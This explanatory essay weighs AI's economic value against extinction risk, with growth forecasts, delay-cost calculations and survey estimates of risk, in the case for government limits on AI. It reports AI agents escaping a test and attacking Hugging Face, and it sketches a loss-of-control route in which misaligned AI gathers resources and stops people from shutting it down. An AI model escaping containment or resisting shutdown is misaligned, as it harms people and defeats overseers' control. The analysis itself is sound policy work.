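# AI's Economic Value, the Risk of Human Extinction, and the Case for Government Limits on AI Development

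## The question and the argument in four premises

Companies already earn money from artificial intelligence (AI), and many of the people who build it expect it to cure diseases and make the world far richer. Some of them also think it could kill everyone. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Veiga (2026) recalls in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. The debate over limits on AI development is about what governments should do if both beliefs are right. A limit is any government rule that slows, sets conditions on or forbids the development of AI models. A mild limit might require companies to test a model before they release it. Pacing would make frontier models (the most capable ones in existence) improve more slowly. A pause would temporarily stop the development of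 more capable models. A ban would have no end date, and people who propose one usually want it to apply to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The debate sharpened on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic (the maker of Claude). He had spent three years training models, first at its rival OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then at Anthropic, and he posted that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two researchers still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting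 AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share code. Amodei wanted to place outside evaluators in every leading company, then have companies in democracies coordinate, then try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

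Anthropic had already raised the idea of a slowdown in June, and in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies petitioned the US government for help with pacing (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). Then, within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, by Berkowitz's count in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among the opponents. Members of Congress from both parties asked for new rules, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. President Donald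 Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, thought the fears were "becoming a panic", according to an interview in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

### The four premises

Anyone who wants a government to limit AI in order to prevent extinction has to defend four claims:

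1. Advanced AI carries a real risk of human extinction.
2. A government limit on development would lower that risk.
3. The reduction in risk is worth more than the benefits the limit would forgo.
4. The state may coerce people for this reason.

Let p be the probability of extinction without the limit, q the probability with it, L the loss from extinction, and B the benefits forgone. Premise 1 is then the claim that p is large enough to matter, premise 2 that q is smaller than p, and premise 3 that (p − q) × L is greater than B. The limit's expected benefit depends on p − q. Someone who puts p at 10 percent but thinks a particular law would lower it only to 9.9 percent is weighing 0.1 percent of L against B, not 10 percent of L.

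Premise 4 does not appear in the inequality. A policy can do more good than harm and still be something no state may do. The standard example is taking one healthy person's organs to save five patients. Premises 2, 3 and 4 must also concern the same limit, because a compulsory two-month test and a permanent ban have different values of q and B and coerce people to very different degrees. An argument cannot justify either limit by using the ban to show how far the risk would fall and the test to show how little would be lost.

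### Who denies what

Trump denies premise 1, and his word "hoax" suggests he puts the probability near zero, though by Veiga's account he had acknowledged a need for some regulation the day before. His other argument, that limits help China, would apply even if the risk were real. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the dangerous system may come from China instead, and the United States will have lost its lead without lowering p. This objection to premise 2 is strong against any limit that binds only one country. It is weaker against an agreement between governments, which is why Amodei's plan ends with one.

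Huang and Sacks each doubt both the risk and the remedy. Huang calls the risks overblown and thinks market forces make new laws unnecessary, since a company should pace itself until it is confident it has something the market would appreciate. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the labs to slow down on their own if they wish. He prefers product liability law, which lets injured people sue a manufacturer, to a system of government approval.

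Zuckerberg denies premise 2 more directly. He accepts that labs must train their models safely, but argues that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to do so, and faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm. This argument is reasonable for ordinary harms, but liability is a weak deterrent against extinction because nobody would be left to sue. The remaining incentive is the staff's own wish to stay alive, and Marks's account suggests that this has not been enough. He wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The evidence from the summer is mixed. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated what their models had done, but OpenAI also began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

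Some supporters of a slowdown also have doubts about premise 2. Musk thinks a government official without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to tell whether a model is fit for release, and suggests giving competitors a week or two to review it. An agreement among companies to slow down becomes a government limit only when a government requires it, so a person can want the slowdown and remain unsure about the law. The general case for premise 2 comes from Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the chance of disaster depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and is not fixed. If so, people can lower the risk, but it doesn't follow that any given law would.

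Few of the public opponents explicitly deny premise 3. The closest they come is the worry, which The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) attributes to many in the administration, that a pause would crash a stock market heavy with AI shares. Some economists and philosophers deny the premise more carefully. The economists ask how much extra growth would compensate people for a given risk of death, and the philosophers count the old and sick people who would die while a slowdown delayed their cures. On premise 4, The Week notes that some Republicans oppose AI regulation on principle. Someone who thinks the state has no right to restrict research because of a speculative harm could accept the other three premises and still reject the conclusion.

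Some critics of Amodei disagree with him about who should have the power to limit AI, without opposing limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when Amodei's own company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but insisted that a handful of entities must not control it.

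### What the value of AI proves

Appeals to AI's economic value tend to conflate three claims: that AI is valuable, that a limit would destroy that value, and that the value outweighs the risk. On 14 September Trump telephoned Huang during a podcast interview and said that data centers "make people wealthy" and are the oil of the next 20 to 25 years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*. If he is right, that establishes only the first claim. Amodei, who wants to slow down, would agree that AI is valuable, since he expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

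Whether a limit would destroy the value depends on the limit. A pause on new frontier models would leave the existing ones running, and businesses would go on finding uses for them. Pacing takes away less than a pause. Altman expects progress under it to stay rapid, though slower than it could be. If a model would produce $100 billion of benefits every year from 2028 onward, a rule that postponed it to 2029 would cost one year's $100 billion, plus whatever effect the delay has on later models, while a permanent ban on that model would cost the full $100 billion every year.

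A large loss may still be worth bearing. To show that the value outweighs the risk, an opponent of limits has to compare B with (p − q) × L, not just show that B is large. Supporters make a similar mistake when they treat the risk of extinction as settling the matter without asking how much of that risk their proposal would remove.

### Extinction and lesser disasters

Extinction means that every human dies. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that includes extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, such as an irreversible loss of control to AI systems that leave people alive. Public discussion often confuses the two. The research group AI Impacts conducted the best-known survey of machine-learning researchers in 2022. According to Nolan's summary, the survey asked about extinction "or similarly severe outcomes" together, so its answers are not probabilities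 of extinction alone.

Other disasters would be terrible but less severe than either of these, because they wouldn't be permanent. Amodei specifically feared that in the following six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A disease that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave some 80 million people, about the population of Germany. The evidence for these smaller disasters is much better than the evidence for extinction, but it doesn't by itself support an argument that rests on extinction. Someone who rejects premise 1 may still have good reasons to want limits, because cyberattacks and pandemics are worth preventing too.

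Writers on the subject usually name two routes to extinction. One is misuse, in which a person or government that wants to kill on an enormous scale uses AI to do what they could not do alone, such as engineer a pathogen. The model has to be capable enough to help, its safeguards have to fail, and the disease has to reach everyone, including people on remote islands, which is much harder than causing a terrible pandemic. The other is loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Training produces a system with goals its developers did not intend (misalignment), and the system becomes capable enough to pursue them, gather money and computers, and stop people from switching it off. People then die because they are in its way, or because nothing in its goals protects them. The July attack on Hugging Face resembles the early steps of this route, since the agents went after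 targets nobody had asked them to attack. However, it hurt no one, and some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Veiga cites, found early signs of some of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the likelihood of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

### Spending on safety and restricting development

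A government can fund alignment research without delaying any AI model. This requires no coercion beyond ordinary taxes, so the case for it barely depends on premise 4. A calculation that society should spend a few percent of its income on making AI safer therefore does not by itself justify a pause.

Amodei changed his mind on this point in September. Anthropic had long invested in preventing the risks, but he now believed that capabilities also had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up. He still thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly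 reduce the danger. If he is right, restriction and spending on prevention are both necessary, and the value of a limit depends on how people use the extra time.

### Four concepts for weighing the risk

The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If a typical person would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million, which is roughly the figure used in US policy. At that value, 10,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death among them. It is not the amount one person would accept in exchange for certain death, and it may not apply when the risk is of everyone dying at once.

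The hazard rate is the chance that a disaster happens in a given month or year, if it has not happened already. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a decade is a hazard rate of about 1.05 percent a year. A one-year pause in AI development that leaves the later hazard rate unchanged makes only that year safer. If researchers use the pause to halve the hazard rate, the risk over the following decade falls to about 5 percent.

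An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the one who decides to cause it. If a company with 5,000 employees does something with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, of which its own employees account for 0.005. Even managers who care a great deal about their colleagues' lives would ignore almost all of the expected harm if those were the only lives they considered.

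Diminishing marginal utility is the principle that an extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being the richer that person is. A common assumption is that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If so, going from $50,000 a year to $100,000 does someone as much good as going from $100,000 to $200,000, though the second increase is twice as large. So as AI makes people richer, each further dollar from AI is worth less to them, and they will want more dollars in return for risking their lives.

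## What AI is worth and what a limit would cost

The benefits lost to a limit (B above) depend on how much AI adds to people's lives and how much of that the limit takes away. Economists have begun to measure what AI adds today, but most of B lies in the future, and forecasts range from about 1 percent of extra output over a decade to more than 10 percent every year.

### What AI has added so far

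AI's most visible economic effect is the construction of data centers. US companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment inside them, or 2.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces). *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the present with a simulated economy that never had the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra investment is imported, and imports don't count toward US GDP. The effect doubled to about 0.6 percent when he included the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend.

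These figures measure the effect of building AI, not any productivity gains from using it. They are relevant to the worry that a pause would crash the stock market. If the data-center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after, well short of a recession. This is weak reassurance, because Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly.

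US productivity growth has picked up, but AI probably explains little of the improvement. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that most of the pickup came before the current AI models, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is more skeptical. It reports that growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and equipment do not explain, was just 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, after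 a correction for how hard firms were working their existing staff and machines. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the think tank EIG (2026), finds convincing evidence of gains at individual businesses in a few case studies, but thinks AI is too new, and productivity too hard to measure, for anyone to be certain of an effect on the whole economy.

GDP also misses most of the value people get from a free chatbot. To estimate that value, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a single, randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each price, they estimated that the average user in March 2026 would need $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July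 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026, a little over half a percent of GDP. The offers were hypothetical, so people may have misjudged what they would accept. On the other hand, 12 percent refused even $500, and the method doesn't count any value above that amount.

The respondents were valuing the loss of every AI tool, but a pause on new models would leave existing tools available. If a pause had frozen models as they were in July 2025, users would have kept the average value of $98 a month they already got and missed the later increase of $26.50. For 115 million users, that is about $37 billion a year by March 2026, roughly a fifth of the total. The true loss could be smaller, because people also learn to get more out of the same tool, or larger, if better models attracted some of the new users.

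Much of the research on AI in medicine has been about what AI might do. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 1,291 studies published up to the end of 2024. Of the studies on health, about half predicted good effects, but two-thirds were conceptual, meaning that they reasoned about AI's effects without measuring any. AI is already speeding up some of the science that medicine depends on, and Carollo and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system for protein research. Such discoveries take years to become treatments, so even a very large benefit might not yet appear in health statistics.

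### Why the forecasts differ so much

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024, the year he won the Nobel prize in economics. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect tasks that make up 20 percent of GDP, that firms would profit from automating 23 percent of those, that automation would cut their costs by 27 percent, and that labor's share of the value was 53.5 percent. Multiplying these (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535) gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those of the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent into the same formula and got 6.8 percent. Each of their inputs is at most about three times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply, so their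 result is ten times as large.

Acemoglu's estimate has barely changed since 2024. In June 2026 he expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.55 percent and GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent over the next decade, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026). He thinks that most studies of AI at work look at easy, well-defined tasks, and that AI is still bad at hard ones. AI models have improved enormously since 2024, so his estimate depends heavily on AI remaining bad at hard tasks. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also gives a low estimate, with AI raising GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, but warns that the estimate rests on limited early data.

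Anthropic's research institute published a much wider range in September. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled three paths to 2030 without predicting which would happen. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), GDP in 2030 would be 1.6 percent larger than without AI if people use AI for 4 percent of tasks, 8.3 percent larger if they use it for 12 percent, and 32 percent larger if AI does nearly a third of the economy's work. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a stake in how people see the technology's value, but its lowest scenario is close to what independent economists expect.

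Most experts expect something in the lower part of this range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the public. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that also funds work on AI safety, paid for the study. The median forecast in every group was US GDP growth of about 2.5 percent a year. When asked to suppose that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts still expected growth of only around 4 percent. They disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

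Some people who build AI expect much faster growth. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and others have predicted 30 percent or an economy that doubles annually (Moll and Imas, 2026, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*). Moll and Imas, both economists, think AI's abilities are already exploding, but they consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Growth of 4.7 percent a year would double incomes in 15 years, while 16.6 percent would multiply them by ten.

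The high forecasts differ from the low ones mainly in assuming that AI can replace people in almost everything, including research. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work to make, and AI takes over 90 of them at almost no cost. The same workforce can then make ten times as much, but no more, because people still have to do the other 10 hours. If AI takes over 99 hours, output can rise a hundredfold. If it takes over all 100, the number of workers no longer limits output, which can grow as fast as machines can build more machines. AI that does research by itself would speed this up further by improving the machines. Moll and Imas accept that this works in theory, but they doubt that automation will be that fast or complete, since people will still want things that need human contact, messy physical work or scarce materials. They also doubt that there will be enough buyers and investment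 for all the extra output.

This assumption also affects the other side of the inequality, because a system that can do research and replace people almost everywhere closely resembles the one that people who worry about extinction have in mind. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* quotes Charles Jones, an economist who has modeled how much extinction risk faster growth could justify, who suspects that "maybe those two things go together". Opponents of limits therefore can't weigh the benefits of explosive growth against the risk from today's chatbots, nor can supporters weigh the dangers of superintelligence against Acemoglu's small benefits.

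### What a one-year delay costs

A hypothetical country has a GDP of $85,000 a head, which grows 2 percent a year without AI. AI would raise growth to 3 percent for ten years, and a limit would delay the start of those ten years by one year. In year 1, GDP would be 3 percent above its starting level without the limit and 2 percent above it with the limit, a gap of 1 percent of starting GDP. Both economies would then grow 3 percent a year, so the gap would grow at the same rate and reach 1.3 percent of starting GDP in year 10. In year 11, the delayed economy would still grow 3 percent while the other returned to 2 percent. Both would then have had ten fast years and one slow one, so they would be the same size and the delay would cost nothing more.

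The whole loss is therefore the sum of ten gaps:

0.01 × (1 + 1.03 + 1.03² + … + 1.03⁹) = 0.01 × 11.46 ≈ 0.11 of a year's GDP

At $85,000 a head that is about $9,700, spread over ten years. If AI raises growth to 10 percent instead, the gap in year 1 is 0.08 and grows by 10 percent a year:

0.08 × (1 + 1.10 + 1.10² + … + 1.10⁹) = 0.08 × 15.94 ≈ 1.27 years' GDP

That is about $108,000 per person. The table adds two of the forecasts above and compares the delay with a ban that prevents all the extra growth from AI.

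| Growth with AI, for ten years | Loss from a one-year delay, in years of GDP | Loss per head from the delay | Loss per head in the first ten years of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13% (adds 1.25% to GDP over the decade, the middle of Lichtenberg's figures for Acemoglu) | 0.014 | $1,200 | $6,700 |
| 3% | 0.11 | $9,700 | $54,000 |
| 4.5% (the middle of Moll and Imas's range) | 0.31 | $26,000 | $142,000 |
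| 10% | 1.27 | $108,000 | $541,000 |

The last column understates the difference between a delay and a ban, because a ban's losses continue after the tenth year. For as long as the ban lasts, GDP stays below what it would have been, by about 9 percent in the 3 percent case and 53 percent in the 10 percent case. A ban on superintelligence alone would cost less if weaker models could provide part of the growth.

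These sums are not discounted. Discounting at 3 percent a year would cut the $9,700 to about $8,300. Diminishing marginal utility matters more in the 10 percent case. In year 10, people in the delayed economy have about $204,000 a head instead of $220,000. They are still more than twice as rich as at the start, so losing $16,000 that year hurts them less than it would hurt someone on $85,000.

The example also assumes that delaying new models by a year would delay all of AI's extra growth by a year. That is probably too pessimistic, since many firms have hardly begun to use existing models. If existing models could supply 0.6 of the extra percentage point of growth and only 0.4 depended on new ones, the loss in the 3 percent case would fall from $9,700 to about $3,900 per person.

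The loss could also be larger than the example suggests. If the country never makes up the missing year of fast growth, perhaps because foreign rivals have taken its markets, its GDP stays about 1 percent lower indefinitely in the 3 percent case and 7 percent lower in the 10 percent case. GDP also leaves out most of the value of a longer life, so these figures do not include the harm to people who die waiting for a cure. That harm is part of a separate argument, that delay causes deaths.

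### Who gains and who loses

The $9,700 loss per person is an average, and some people would lose more than others. So far, much of the gain has gone to people who own shares. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about 40 percent of the value US public companies have gained since OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Those seven have more than tripled in value, while the value of the others has risen by about half. Users have gained unequally too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the average user would want $124.50 to give up AI for a month, but half of users would do it for about $11. Frequent users value AI most, and income makes little difference, which suggests that free tools benefit many people who are not rich.

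Workers may lose even if the economy grows. In the third quarter of 2026 they received 52.7 percent of US business output in pay and benefits, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. AI can't have caused much of the decline, since Carollo and colleagues find only small and mixed effects on jobs so far, but many economists expect it to reduce workers' share further. Acemoglu predicts that it will widen the gap between income from capital and income from labor. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, unemployment is nearly 12 percent in 2030 even though the economy is 32 percent larger. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey thought that very rapid progress would leave the richest tenth of households with 80 percent of all wealth by 2050. In that case, the survey's experts also expected AI to eliminate around 10 million jobs by 2050.

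A delay postpones these losses along with the gains. A shareholder would wait an extra year for higher profits, while someone whose job AI would have replaced would keep a year's wages. If most of the gain goes to people who are already rich, a delay reduces well-being by less than its dollar value suggests. It reduces well-being by more if AI mainly brings cheap medical advice and teaching to people who can't afford them now. Governments could also tax the gains to compensate the people who lose, but only after the growth has happened, so the possibility of compensation is a reason to want the growth sooner.

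### The cost of complying with a rule

Complying with a limit also costs money, because companies have to hire staff, run tests, pay auditors and write reports. Analysts usually estimate this cost by listing what a rule requires and pricing the hours and fees. The estimates depend a good deal on who makes them, since a company that will have to pay has a reason to guess high and an agency that wants the rule has a reason to guess low. They also leave out the projects that companies never start because of the rule. To detect those, economists can compare similar firms just above and just below the size at which the rule begins to apply. This works well when a rule covers thousands of firms, but badly for frontier models, because only a handful of companies make them and those companies are very different from one another.

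For frontier developers, delays are likely to cost far more than complying with rules. If five companies each spend $50 million a year on compulsory tests, that comes to about $7 a head over ten years in a country of 340 million people. If the tests also delay all of AI's extra growth by two months, the loss in the 3 percent example is a sixth of $9,700, or about $1,600 a head, which is more than 200 times as much. Running the tests while the developer is still finishing the model avoids most of this loss. A government that wants to keep B small should therefore worry more about how long a test delays a release than about how much the test costs.

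The direct cost matters more for small companies. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a $500,000 audit, but the same audit could bankrupt a start-up with ten employees. Exempting small developers avoids this problem but leaves their models unexamined. It may also encourage some firms to stay just under the threshold.

A limit can also offset some of its cost by preventing damage. Moll and Imas list as one condition for double-digit growth that AI causes no cyberattacks that destroy economic value, such as the botnet attack that Amodei fears. If a rule removed a 10 percent chance of a $500 billion attack, it would save an expected $50 billion, or about $150 per person in the same country. That is about twenty times the cost of the compulsory tests, but less than a tenth of the cost of a two-month wait.

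## How likely extinction is and whether the estimates can guide policy

People often use a number to try to settle premise 1, that advanced AI carries a real risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade was one person's judgment. Researchers have also collected estimates from thousands of others, whose answers to a single question have ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

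### What researchers and forecasters expect

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals within the past year. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5 percent, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

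Many of the people who took the risk seriously were optimistic overall. About 68 percent of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of them still saw at least a 5 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included a question about extinction alone. The 169 participants, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, were experts on various threats to humanity and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. They spent months trying to change one another's minds, and mostly failed. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The AI experts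 also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter answering 12 percent or more and another quarter answering 0.25 percent or less.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions every month. The questions in May and June 2026 were about catastrophe, which the organizers defined as the death within five years of more than 10 percent of the people alive. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

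Extinction is less likely than catastrophe, since a disaster can kill a tenth of humanity without killing everyone. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for a catastrophe of this size was 12 percent, four times their estimate for extinction. The superforecasters' median was 2.13 percent, nearly six times their estimate for extinction. If similar proportions hold now, the panel's 10 percent for catastrophe corresponds to an extinction risk of roughly 2 percent. This conversion is crude, but it is better than treating the 10 percent as an estimate of extinction risk.

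People who work on the problem give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, according to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*.

| Who answered | Event | By when | Median |
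|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
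| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |

### Why the answers differ so much

The estimates differ partly because respondents were asked different questions. Grace and colleagues set no date, so their respondents could count an extinction in the year 2500. The safety leaders were estimating disempowerment as well as extinction, and one of them put extinction below 10 percent but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment. In the online discussion of that survey, a commenter quoted a guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that an AI takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of leading to extinction. On that guess, a 20 percent chance of takeover implies a 5 percent chance of extinction.

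Wording can change survey answers even when two questions mean nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation that well. The forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The answers about extinction probably depend on wording too, since this change moved the forecast by almost 70 years. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers objected to the survey for this reason and because of its funding links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

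The choice of respondents has an even larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the risk, using a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, three times the mean among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who go to such events, or to summits on existential risk, are mostly worried already.

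There may be a bias in the other direction among ordinary AI researchers. Many of them know little about the main ideas of AI safety research, and the least worried tend to be the least familiar with those ideas, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps only worried people bother to learn them. Ananya Karanam of University College London reports that 3 percent of AI researchers in another survey named a threat to human existence as their greatest concern. That is compatible with the median estimate of 5 percent, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and worry more about harms that seem certain.

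Estimates of the risk also depend on how fast AI is expected to progress, and the 2022 forecasters expected too little. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so. Anyone who rated the risk low because powerful AI seemed far away now has less reason to do so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, a growing share of the panel's superforecasters thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century", comparable to electricity, and this became their most common answer.

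This doesn't show that the high estimates of extinction are right, though. On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their views of the long-run risk. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why they disagreed. Much of their disagreement came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

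### The case against using the numbers

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's 10 percent estimate sounds scientific although no data support it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had already used this complaint to argue against basing government policy on such estimates. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by citing past cases, deducing it from a theory, or relying on personal judgment, but that none of these works for extinction from AI.

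An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and choosing a different one might change the insurer's estimate by about 20 percent. Human extinction from AI has no good reference class. People have suggested the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species, but neither helps estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

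Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and how people govern them, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

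The estimates therefore rest on judgment, and the judgments differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the AI expert at the 75th percentile gave an estimate at least 100 times as high as the superforecaster at the 25th. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the sort of speculation that anyone might engage in. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

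Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record would not help a government decide which forecasters to trust about extinction. Forecasters F and G each predict a great many events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1 percent, even for an event whose true probability is one in a million. G would exaggerate that risk ten-thousandfold, yet score almost as well as F overall.

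Under a common scoring method, the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a true probability r below 0.01, G's expected penalty exceeds F's by (0.01 − r)². For all other events their penalties are the same on average. Since only 1 percent of events are that unlikely, G's average disadvantage over all events is tiny:

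∫ (0.01 − r)² dr, from r = 0 to r = 0.01, = 0.01³ ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00000033

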